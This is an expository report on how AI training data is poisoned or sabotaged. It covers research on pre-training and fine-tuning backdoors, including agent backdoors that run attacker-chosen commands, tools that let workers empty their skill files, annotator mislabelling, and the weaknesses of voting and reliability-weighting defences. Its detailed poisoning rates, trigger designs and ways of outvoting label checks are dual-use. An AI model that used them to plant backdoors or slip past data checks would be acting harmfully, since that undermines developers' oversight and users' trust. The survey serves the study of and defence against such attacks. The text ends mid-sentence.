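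At a dose of 0.001%, the false articles were a tiny share of The Pile, but they made up a far larger share of the text on the small number of medical terms they covered. According to the supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common in The Pile and the names of particular drugs are among the rarest, so a false article about a drug would usually make up a larger share of the text on its subject. The models also drew their completions at random, so a false claim could appear in some answers while remaining less likely than the true one. This fits the small increase of 4.8%, which left most completions unchanged.

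The benchmark scores did not change because the benchmarks included questions from medical exams, which cover a whole profession's knowledge, and errors about a few drugs or vaccines hardly affect the average score.

### What later training removes

After pre-training, a model usually goes through fine-tuning and preference training, and often reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Later training may therefore remove a backdoor introduced at an early stage before anyone uses the model.

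In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four aims, then gave the models ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), three of the effects measurably survived: gibberish after a trigger, leaking of the hidden prompt, and a bias in the model's beliefs. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests lasted less well. The gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The bias needed no trigger and shifted answers for every user, for instance towards one of two products in a comparison.

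Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor persisted less when later training opposed it. In an appendix, they describe simulating a safety stage for the models with the German trigger, using German questions with English answers. After training on about 100 such examples, the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been very reliable, worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger. Additional pre-training on ordinary text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

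Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tracked the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data through preference training. They fine-tuned four models of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced that figure to nearly zero in all four models, whether the researchers used a reward model or trained directly on the preference pairs.

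Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it. They base this on runs in which they poisoned two stages of training. In one model, poisoned preference pairs alone produced a fully reliable backdoor only at 2% of the pairs, but 1% or less was nearly as effective when about 22 fine-tuning examples were also poisoned. Poisoning a reward model's data did almost nothing by itself, even at 5%, but it worked in combination with poisoned fine-tuning. These runs support the conclusion only indirectly, because the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data instead of following it. They do show that testing one stage at a time can make a system look safer than it is.

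*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the effects of poisoned data can survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with false documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The false documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

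With a trigger that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of the test prompts after all three clean stages. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so this figure overstates the rate for a single attempt. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. Both figures rose with model size. On ordinary prompts the agents almost never ran the command, and they scored the same as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

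Clean fine-tuning strengthened this backdoor. It was weak right after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The model learned that format during fine-tuning, and the hidden behaviour appeared with it. The two later stages changed little. A company that tests a model only before fine-tuning could miss a backdoor of this kind.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Later training removes a behaviour most effectively when its examples show the model doing the opposite in similar situations, as the English answers did in Souly's experiment and the preference for harmless replies did in Sanderson's. Clean data for a computer agent mostly shows ordinary commands and never addresses the false rule. The form of the false data also matters. Hu and colleagues compared documents that state the false rule as a fact with documents that imitate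 a conversation in which an agent follows it. With the more effective trigger, the attack succeeded in the largest model 92.7% of the time with the statements and 3.2% with the imitations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the imitations teach a habit of responding, which later conversations overwrite, while the statements teach something more like a belief, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. That would also explain why the biased beliefs in the 2024 experiment lasted better than compliance with harmful requests, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody looked inside the models to check.

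However, a backdoor appears to need many documents to persist. A rate of 0.1% in this experiment means about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times what Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. At a rate twenty times higher it worked on 0.8%, so chance plays a large part at these levels. A small, nearly constant number of documents may be enough for a simple backdoor that nobody trains against, but this experiment doesn't support that claim for a complicated backdoor that has to survive the training that turns a model into an agent.

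### What one worker could change

In a workforce of 5,000, the average agent supplies 0.02% of the energy company's conversations. If the company fine-tunes its assistant on 100,000 conversations, 20 come from that agent, fewer than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples needed in the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo. If it uses a million, the agent's share is still 0.02%, but that is now 200 conversations, well above the number needed in the experiment. Larger datasets therefore do little to protect a company against a single employee with a narrow aim, though they protect against general degradation as well as smaller ones do.

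This comparison overstates what an employee could do, because the researchers wrote both sides of every poisoned example. A trigger has to appear in the model's input, and in a support conversation the customer writes the input. A support agent who controls only the replies cannot easily plant an invented word there, though an annotator who writes both the questions and the answers can. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, among whom an attacker could hide, but they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack much less than that of poisoning web data.

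An ordinary support worker could more realistically teach a model a wrong answer to a rare question than plant a backdoor. The wrong answer needs no trigger, and few correct examples would counteract it if colleagues seldom get the question. Whether it lasts depends on decisions the worker can't influence, such as which conversations the company selects and whether later training covers the same question. None of these studies tested an employee with a normal workload and no knowledge of the training process, so the researchers' success rates are best read as an upper limit.

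One person has more influence where the dataset is small, and a worker who records demonstrations for a robot may well supply a large part of such a dataset. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square, using 320 recordings by an experienced operator. They added three poisoned recordings that paired a trigger word in the instruction with a fixed arm position. The robot then failed in all 90 attempts with the trigger word, but still succeeded about half the time without it, as before. Even with no poisoned recordings, the success rate with the trigger word was only 27.8%, and a single poisoned recording reduced it to 6.7%. Each recording lasts 15 seconds and contains many separate movements, so three recordings are not comparable to three sentences. The experiment covers only one task and one model.

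Almost no one with ordinary access can make a model worse overall. If one of the 5,000 agents falsified every conversation, that agent would supply 0.02% of the data, a fiftieth of the amount needed for a 1% poisoning rate. The damage would be about a fiftieth of the damage at 1% if harm is proportional to the rate, and 1/2,500 of it if harm grows with the square of the rate. For 1% of the conversations the assistant learns from to be false, 50 agents would have to falsify everything they write, and the company would have to train on all of it.

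## Corrupting the record of one's own work

Employers make AI copies of workers' jobs from the records those workers leave behind. Chen (2026), a legal scholar, calls the practice "employee distillation and cloning" and lists emails, chats, documents, meeting transcripts, code reviews and traces of behaviour as its raw material. A support agent who supplies 0.02% of a team's conversations may supply all the material for a copy of their own job. Workers do not need to understand machine learning to spoil such a copy. Employers sometimes ask them to write the material themselves, and they can write it badly.

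### How work becomes material for AI

The easiest way to turn somebody's work into something an AI agent can use is to write it up as a skill file, which requires no model training. The file is plain text, so workers and managers can see exactly what the agent will read. Anthropic introduced the format for Claude in late 2025, and according to The World of Chinese (2026), Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs adopted it. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* (Luo, Tang and Han) describes a team at a cloud provider in Seattle that wrote its experience and security rules into skills, which an agent now uses for the first check of new code. An engineer there said the skills captured what the team knew and did not copy any one person.

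An employer can also load documents into a retrieval library, or fine-tune a model on finished work such as support conversations. Screen recordings are suited to training agents that operate a computer. The employer can pair each screen with the employee's next action, so that a model learns to predict the action from the screen.

### The colleague.skill project

On 30 March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a program called colleague.skill on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* reports that Zhou called it a whim, spent less than four hours on it and wanted to save people repetitive work. On GitHub he wrote that it was for when a colleague quits and leaves a mountain of unmaintained documents. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that he wanted to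 preserve his team's institutional memory. These accounts are compatible, and none of them describes him as setting out to help employers get rid of anyone.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program works. The user names a colleague and supplies material about them, such as chat logs, emails, work documents, screenshots, or exports from Slack and its Chinese counterparts Feishu and DingTalk. A language model extracts the person's work procedures, standards and rules of thumb and, separately, how they communicate. The program puts the results into two documents that the user can edit, and combines them into a skill file. If the colleague reviewed code, the file might include an instruction for an agent to check authentication, input validation and exposure of sensitive data first.

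The program also accepts corrections in ordinary language. If a user types that the real person would have objected at some point, the program adds this to the file and keeps the previous version so the user can restore it.

People in China began to speak of "distilling" a colleague. In AI the word normally means training a small model to imitate a larger one, but colleague.skill produces instructions for a general-purpose model to read and doesn't train anything. In an interview for *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026), Xiao Bo, an AI product manager, compares such agents to actors who play different roles with the same brain.

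The project received more than 6,600 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) in its first five days, according to The World of Chinese, and about 18,500 by late May, according to Zhou and colleagues. But users can star a project without using it, and Jiang describes this one as a meme among young workers who were uneasy about their jobs. The figures are better evidence of that unease than of how many offices use the program. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the skills reproduce a person faithfully or improve anyone's work, and say that finding out would take studies with people and real tasks.

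Hou describes a gaming media company in Shandong that tried something similar. After an employee resigned, the company kept an AI double of him with his consent. The double answered routine questions, organised spreadsheets and prepared slides, and a source at the company said it was not as smart as the real person.

Other employers ask staff to write the files. Industry insiders told Hou that companies around the world now rank workers by how many AI skills they have, and that some require employees to submit them. Luo and colleagues mention an intern at a large technology company who had to hand over skill projects when she left. How common this is remains unclear. The strongest claim, that major technology firms "universally" require it, comes from kokimemo's *Anti-distill Skill*, a post announcing a tool workers could use against the practice.

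An employer that ranks people by the number of skills they submit will get many files with little in them, even if nobody fears for their job. Hou describes a worse incentive, which is that writing more detailed weekly reports makes a person easier to replace. A conscientious employee who realizes this has a reason to write less, with or without a special tool.

### The anti-distillation tool

The tool, usually called the anti-distillation skill, appeared within a week of colleague.skill going viral, according to Luo and colleagues. A worker gives it a document written for the employer. The tool replaces the useful content with correct but empty text, then returns the emptied version for the company and a complete one for the worker to keep.

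China Daily, the newspaper Hou wrote for, tried it on a piece of advice for feature writers. The original advice was to open with a character in a specific scene and let dialogue or a decision reveal the theme. In the emptied version, this became a statement that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect you want.

BestHub's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI* gives similar examples for programmers. In one, the original rule requires every key in a particular database to have an expiry time and reviewers to reject code without one. The cleaned version says that cache use follows team conventions. In another example, about character, the original notes that the person first looks for outside causes when a problem arises and never volunteers an admission of fault. The cleaned version has them review the full background before locating the cause, so an AI colleague that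 followed it would behave better than the human one.

Reports give two names for the maker. Hou and Luo et al. name Deng Xiaoxian, a law graduate who works as an AI product manager, while the announcement came from the kokimemo account, which belongs to someone known as Koki Xu. They are probably the same person, though none of these sources says so outright. Each speaks as the maker of a tool with the same name and purpose and the same emptied version for the company, and neither mentions a partner.

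Deng told Luo and colleagues that she was not against AI, only its malicious use, and that the tool was defensive. Handing over an emptied file still fits the strict definition of sabotage if the worker does it to make the AI copy worse, and the tool would be pointless if the copy were just as good. Unlike a worker who openly refuses, the worker also passes the file off as complete. The effect is closer to a data strike than to poisoning, because the company gets less information about the work but no false information about it.

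It is not known whether anyone has used the tool against an employer. Luo and colleagues report more than 4 million views in four days, but that doesn't show how many people used it, and a newspaper ran the trial Hou describes. None of the accounts identifies an employee who submitted an emptied file or a company that found one. There may well be unreported cases, since anyone who got away with it would have good reason to keep quiet.

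Some related projects are milder. An AI researcher using the pseudonym Lu Cheng made keep-a-hand.skill, which helps workers identify the abilities that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgment, and withhold them while still giving the company standard procedures that work. Even the colleague.skill gallery contains an anti-distillation template, *本科生科研组反蒸馏.skill*, for undergraduates who are about to leave a research group and whose adviser wants to distil them.

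A few projects propose actually poisoning the records. *GhostShield*, listed on ClawHub, and *incinerate*, listed on ClaudSkills, offer to add false or polluting material to a person's records so that an AI copy of that person fails. The GhostShield listing showed 130 downloads and no stars. Workers seem to have found the idea of giving their employer an empty document much more appealing, or at least more enjoyable to share.

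### Recordings of employees at Meta

In April 2026 Meta launched its Model Capability Initiative, which collects employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and the context on their screens to train AI agents. Luo and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as saying the company wanted to "learn how smart people work". The launch coincided with mass layoffs. Employees called Meta an "employee data extraction factory", distributed flyers and circulated a petition that cited labour law.

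This was open protest, not sabotage. No Meta employee is known to have fed the software false data, although they had the motive, and many of them would understand better than most workers what false data does to a model.

Falsifying a recording is also harder than emptying a document. The software captures the work itself, so an employee has to do the job badly or pretend to work to produce a bad example. An engineer who clicks around aimlessly for an hour has an hour's less work to show while the company is deciding whom to lay off, and adds only an hour of noise to a dataset built from many people's work.

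No case of deliberately falsified records has come to light in call centres either, or among factory workers whom employers film to train robots. The Korean call-centre staff who resisted AI said they refused it. A factory worker who wanted to mislead a robot would have to handle the part wrongly on camera, possibly in front of a supervisor, and would leave a faulty part as evidence. The robot-arm experiment in which three poisoned recordings were enough shows that small sets of demonstrations are vulnerable, but researchers with no production target to meet made those recordings.

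### Who would notice an emptied file

The anti-distillation tool has three strengths, which keep about 80%, 60% and 40% of the core content. Its announcement recommends the mildest, which keeps the most, where the company reviews files thoroughly, so workers there would still hand over most of what they wanted to protect.

Reading the file reveals the sabotage only if the reader knows the job. An editor would immediately see that the section on openings gave no useful advice, but a personnel department that only counts submissions would not. Vague documentation is also normal. Many people write "follow the team's conventions" because they are busy or hate writing documentation. This makes sabotage harder to detect, but it also means that an emptied file does about as much damage as ordinary bad documentation, which companies have always had to deal with.

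A bigger problem for the worker is that the document is rarely the only record. Zhou built colleague.skill to read chat logs, emails and review comments, which the company already has. A programmer who has spent three years rejecting code without expiry times has left that rule in hundreds of comments, and emptying the handover document doesn't remove them. A company that compared the comments with the document might also wonder why the document was so much vaguer.

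Colleagues' files overlap as well. Suppose that k people know a rule and that each leaves it out of their file with probability p, independently of the others. The rule disappears from the company's records only if all of them leave it out, which happens with probability

pᵏ

If one person in ten withholds what they know, and three people know a rule, the chance that all three withhold it is one in a thousand. This assumes that they decide independently, so it doesn't hold if they agree to withhold together. Something that only one person knows has no such protection. An emptied file can therefore do the most damage when it comes from someone who has rarely written down what only they know, a person who was already hard to replace before AI.

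The underlying model also makes up for some of what is missing. Its pre-training data included a great deal of writing about databases, so it may well suggest expiry times without instructions, and removing the rule about them may do the company almost no harm. But that data doesn't include the fact that one customer's system breaks whenever somebody updates it on a Friday, so removing the warning about Fridays could lead to a weekend of repairs.

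If an agent with little information in its file keeps giving poor answers, its users will probably notice, and any colleague who knows the right answer can add it. Each correction restores something the worker removed. Reverting to an earlier version is less useful, because a file that was empty from the start has no better version.

An agent's failure doesn't prove sabotage, because an agent built from honest files can also disappoint. Xiao told Hou that AI agents can't replicate the intuition that comes from lived experience, and another product manager, Zheng Jianan, pointed out that a copy stays fixed while the person keeps learning. Zhou and colleagues have not shown that a faithful skill file improves anyone's work, so nobody can say how much worse the work gets when the file has been emptied.

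An employee who submits an emptied file may also never learn whether an agent has read it. Yu Zehui, a lawyer in Beijing, told Luo and colleagues that many companies will not admit to using a particular employee's data to train a model, and that proving a connection between such use and a layoff is equally hard.

Even a successful attempt may not save the job. If the employer tests the AI copy before deciding on dismissals, a useless copy could help the worker. Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts when its chatbot was not good enough, though nothing suggests sabotage. If the employer dismisses people before testing, the failure comes too late to help them, and their remaining colleagues have to deal with it. A human successor would also be given the empty document.

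### Gaps and false instructions

Suppose the energy company's retrieval library has one page on hardship, which says that customers have 60 days to apply for a payment delay. An employee replaces this with an instruction to handle such requests carefully and in line with company policy. When a customer asks about the deadline, the assistant finds the page but no answer in it. A well-designed assistant passes the customer to staff, but a badly designed one may make up a plausible deadline, since language models often answer when they should not. Even an omission can therefore hurt a customer. But the company has a fair chance of noticing, because staff will keep receiving questions that the page was supposed to answer.

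Now suppose the employee changes 60 days to 10. The assistant finds a clear answer on an official page and repeats it. The reply looks right, so the customer has no reason to ask again. If 40 customers a month ask about the deadline and the page stays wrong for three months, 120 people who have nothing to do with the employee's fear of being replaced will hear that they have 10 days. Some of them will already be past the tenth day and will not apply for help they could have had.

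A false instruction in a skill file can also do more harm than a missing one. If a code reviewer leaves out the check for exposed sensitive data, the agent falls back on its default behavior, which may include that check. If the reviewer writes that the check is unnecessary, an agent that follows the file will let through leaks it might otherwise have caught.

A false instruction is a poor way to protect a job, because the assistant appears to work well until somebody notices the error. A version history can then show who changed a number, and that change is much harder to explain than a vague paragraph.

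Even after the page is gone, the company's next assistant can also learn the false deadline if the company fine-tunes it on the 120 conversations in which the current assistant repeated that deadline.

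## False labels from paid annotators, and how they are caught

Unlike an employee who writes a skill file, an annotator often doesn't know which company will use the work or for which job. Katya, a content marketer who blames ChatGPT for the loss of her job, began writing training data for Mercor, which sells such data to AI developers. Her managers called the customer "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for. Her story comes from Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, by way of a Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

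### The job and the people who do it

Several hundred people worked on Katya's project. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

This work is well paid by the standards of the trade. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered $45 an hour and up. Nieman Lab describes a journalist who scored chatbot answers against a list of criteria for Scale AI's platform Outlier, earning $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports a median wage of $15 among the 160 American data workers surveyed. CTV News' *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* reports that the work generally pays a few dollars elsewhere, and describes a Kenyan labeller who spent his days outlining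 wounds in photographs of dead people.

Some annotators think they are training their replacement because they are teaching a model their old profession, as Katya was. Others expect AI to take over the labelling too. In the American survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. A union and a campaign group ran the survey, so the respondents may be more critical than most annotators. Fear of replacement can also be a reason to take the job. One trainer wrote in The Spinoff that they had sensed AI was "coming for our jobs" and applied out of a know-your-enemy impulse.

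An annotator who doesn't know the client can hardly target a particular product. They may not even know whether their answers will train a model or test one. The AI company may know just as little about the annotator, because it often buys the work through several layers of contractors. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI.

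Annotators' working conditions give them reasons for resentment, but stronger reasons to follow instructions. Katya's project stopped after two days and ended a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat. In the American survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) used 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews to study three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They concluded that poverty and dependence leave workers no option but to obey instructions without questioning them. A worker in that position takes a serious risk by deliberately giving wrong answers.

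### One self-declared saboteur

In Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), an anonymous contractor who has trained models for several AI companies says they sometimes picked the worst response to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random, which is careless work rather than sabotage. In the rest of the quotation, published in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubts that it makes much difference, since hundreds of others rate the results too.

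This seems to be the only published account of deliberate mislabelling by a paid annotator. It relies on one person's word, and no outsider has checked the labels. The motive is unclear. The contractor felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work, but neither article mentions fear of losing a job.

No comparable case has come to light in outsourced labelling in Africa or Latin America. Kenyan labellers have protested openly through the Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* presents their protest as a fight against underpayment. According to Arends, managers at Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, looked for workers who might have told journalists about the footage they were labelling from Meta's smart glasses, but they were not looking for false labels.

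The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no annotators sabotage labels. Annotators sign confidentiality clauses, most of the workers in Dzieza's report asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and a labelling company that caught a saboteur would have little reason to tell its customers.

Honest error is far better documented than deliberate mislabeling. More than half of the surveyed Americans who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for anything that ran over. The instructions can also be so confusing that some well-meaning workers will get them wrong. When Dzieza tried the work himself in 2023, he got 43 pages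 of rules. One told him to label leggings but not tights, according to Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023).

Unlike a saboteur, someone who clicks through a batch to collect the money doesn't mind if the answers are right. The same goes for people who paste answers from a chatbot. Several contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their work for doing this, and one told Cox that they "just needed a little boost". HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, quotes a trainer called Carol who wanted to improve the data and began using a language model to check her work for mistakes, because she was terrified of losing her income. Her colleague Alice, in the same article, thinks that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts.

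Pasted answers can still harm a model, since research has found that models trained on AI-generated text can deteriorate badly. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, also quoted in the article, thinks this probably doesn't happen in practice because even 10% human data makes up for it.

### Majority voting

A company can protect itself against all of these by giving the same item to several people and keeping the answer that most of them choose. Suppose that five annotators decide whether a customer's message is a complaint, and that each of them is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

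P = 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

The company pays for five labels instead of one and takes the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from one in ten to less than one in a hundred. If one of the five annotators always gives the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 94.8% of the time. With two such annotators, the other three must all be right, which happens only 72.9% of the time. A single honest annotator would then be more accurate, at 90%, and would cost less.

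Annotators who don't read the message do less harm, because half of their guesses are right:

| Bad annotators among the five | Majority right if they always answer wrongly | Majority right if they guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 80.0% |

These figures depend on the honest annotators making their mistakes independently, and often they don't. If the instructions are confusing, all five may misread them in the same way. Chatbots make this worse. Suppose that three of the five, without meaning any harm or knowing about each other, paste their answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time. Whenever the chatbot is wrong, all three votes are wrong, and so is the majority. The majority is therefore right only 90% of the time, the same as a single annotator, and the money spent on the other four labels is wasted.

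Voting also works only for short answers, because five different essays have no majority and long tasks are expensive to repeat. At $45 an hour, a task like Katya's that took three hours would cost $135, or $675 for five versions. Companies have to rely on reviewers for such work.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task to which the company already knows the answer, mixed in with the ordinary tasks so that the annotator can't tell which it is. Take an honest annotator who is wrong 10% of the time. On 20 gold questions they will miss 2 on average. A saboteur with the same ability who also falsifies a tenth of the answers is wrong on that tenth and on 10% of the rest:

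0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

That makes an average of 3.8 misses out of 20. This differs from the honest annotators' average, but one person's score can easily vary by that much through chance. If the company removes everyone who misses five or more, it will catch about a third of such saboteurs and remove about 4% of the honest annotators.

More gold questions make the two much easier to tell apart. With 200, the honest annotator misses 20 on average and the saboteur 38. Flagging anyone who misses 29 or more would catch about 96% of saboteurs and wrongly flag about 3% of honest annotators. But if one task in twenty is a gold question, an annotator must complete 4,000 tasks to answer 200 of them, and by then the saboteur has submitted about 380 deliberately false labels. The company can withdraw these only if it has recorded who supplied each label.

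Saboteurs are probably rare, in which case most of the people these tests flag would be honest. If 10 of 1,000 annotators are saboteurs, the 20-question test would flag about 43 honest people and 3 saboteurs. The longer test would flag about 27 honest people and nearly all 10 saboteurs. The company could raise the longer test's limit to 35 misses, which would clear almost every honest annotator but catch only about 7 of the saboteurs.

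Even that is too hopeful, because honest annotators have different error rates. A new annotator who gets 19% of the answers wrong will miss as many gold questions as the saboteur, however many the company asks. Gold questions measure accuracy and can't reveal intent. The pattern of the errors is a better guide to whether they were deliberate.

A saboteur who falsifies only one kind of task is harder still to find. If someone with a 10% error rate starts answering every hardship case falsely, and these are 1% of the tasks, their error rate rises only to 10.9%. The answer key is also sometimes wrong, and a specialist who knows better then loses points for a correct answer.

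### Estimating who is reliable

Gold questions cost money, because someone has to establish the right answers first. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that can do without them. It uses only the annotators' answers and works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first estimate of the true one.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these estimates and calculate how often that person is right.
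3. Estimate the true answers again, this time giving reliable annotators more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the full method, step 2 produces a table of errors for each annotator. It may show that someone recognizes nearly every complaint but also marks many ordinary questions as complaints. Step 3 then gives less weight to that person's "complaint" labels than to their "question" labels.

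The weights are easy to calculate for a yes-or-no task in which both answers are equally common and an annotator is equally good at both. If annotator j is right with probability pⱼ, their vote has the weight

wⱼ = ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

The natural logarithm of the odds of being right is 2.2 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and 0 for one who flips a coin. Suppose two annotators at 90% call a message a complaint and three at 60% say it isn't. A simple majority vote would label it as not a complaint. The method instead multiplies the odds, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 in favour of a complaint and 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 against. That is 24 to 1, or a 96% probability that the message is a complaint.

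An annotator who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, which means that the method counts their vote for the opposite answer. Once there are enough labels to estimate their accuracy, the company learns as much from this person as from an honest colleague who is right 90% of the time. It learns nothing from someone who guesses. A saboteur who almost always lies therefore does less damage than a guesser, at least when there are only two possible answers, although the liar does more damage in a simple vote.

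### Annotators who work together

The method works only if the first estimate is mostly right, because it can only measure how far people agree. Suppose three of the five annotators give the same wrong answer to every item. The majority is wrong every time, so in step 2 the three liars look perfect. The two honest annotators agree with the estimates only 10% of the time, so in step 3 the method reverses their answers. Running more rounds doesn't correct the mistake, and a company that dismissed its least reliable annotators based on these scores would dismiss the two honest ones.

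Random assignment makes it unlikely that annotators who agree to give the same false label will outvote the others. If one annotator in twenty belongs to the group and software picks five people at random for each item, the group has a majority on about one item in 860. If one in five belongs, that rises to about one in 17. Gold questions also help, because they compare each annotator's label with an answer the group didn't choose.

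But a group may not need a majority. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods that use the same kind of loop for numbers instead of categories. In one of them the estimate for each item is a weighted average, and an annotator's weight is

w = ln(total distance of all annotators from the estimates / this annotator's own distance)

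so people whose numbers are close to the estimates gain influence. One of the datasets contained 700 texts in which people had rated the strength of an emotion from −100 to 100. There were 38 raters, ten to a text. Fang and colleagues added enough fake raters to make up about 10% of the total, which works out at four people, with one false rating beside the ten honest ones on each text under attack.

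The average error rose to 93.69. This is an average of squared differences on a 200-point scale, so the typical shift was about ten points, which is a lot for one rating among eleven. The fake raters stayed within the range of the honest ratings and behaved much like everyone else where they had little chance of changing the result. This raised their reliability weights, which gave them more influence on other texts. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of fake raters to 20%, the fake raters had higher reliability weights than the honest ones. Fake raters who chose numbers at random increased the error only slightly.

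In the strongest version of the attack, a computer with access to the formula and all the honest ratings optimized every false rating. The attack did less damage when the computer had access to fewer honest ratings. A few annoyed contractors in a chat group would normally see only their own ratings and wouldn't know the formula. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much damage such a group would do, though it does show what a reliability score can miss.

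Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings of each item by size, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average in each group and uses the median of these averages, so that one extreme group can't pull the result far. The second removes the annotators whose absence would change the estimates most. It worked better, but the company has to know that it is under attack and by how many annotators. It may also remove an honest specialist whose disagreement with everybody else has a large effect on the estimates. Neither defence held up fully against large numbers of attackers. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% fake contributors, the first defence still left a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to an error of almost four degrees.

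Newer work has not solved the problem. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that an early defence assumed each label was equally likely to be false, independently of the others. Nobody can guarantee this in practice, and a coordinated group would deliberately violate it. The paper's own defence trains a classifier on labels that a simulated attacker has corrupted, so that the classifier learns to cope with false labels.

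Filters that check the text instead of the person don't do well either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on 5,040 honest and 100 poisoned examples of the kind that people submit for fine-tuning. The filters were a language model acting as judge and three programs that look for unusual text. The best one missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. This score combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of alarms that were correct. Since the programs each flagged about 100 examples, the best one probably found fewer than 40 and raised about 60 false alarms.

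### What a false accusation costs

An annotator wrongly flagged for sabotage can lose their income, while a company that wrongly flags a text loses only one example. Mercor told Cox that when it confirms that someone has used AI on a task, it immediately removes them from the project. If it treats suspected saboteurs the same way, an honest annotator who happened to do badly on 20 gold questions could be out of work the same day. A quarter of the Americans in the union survey already relied on public assistance, mostly for food and medical care.

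Annotators accused of using AI may also never find out why. One document for reviewers on OpenAI projects tells them not to explain their suspicions to annotators, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. That reasoning is sound, but it leaves honest annotators unable to rebut the evidence against them. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very quick work, but plenty of people write that way or work fast without AI. The same document sensibly forbids AI-detection software as unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

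A reliability score based on agreement with the majority penalizes annotators who are right when most others are wrong. A nurse who spots a dangerous dose that four laypeople have passed, or a dialect speaker who recognizes an insult that the others take for a compliment, will lose points on exactly the items where the company needs them.

A company that doubts some labels can often have them redone without deciding whether anyone falsified them. Redoing 400 labels that take a minute each costs $100 if the annotator earns $15 an hour.

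## Corrupting ratings and feedback

An annotator who compares two replies to the same question can corrupt the preference data only by picking the worse reply, and a single bad pick looks like a difference of taste.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn such choices into a reward model, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

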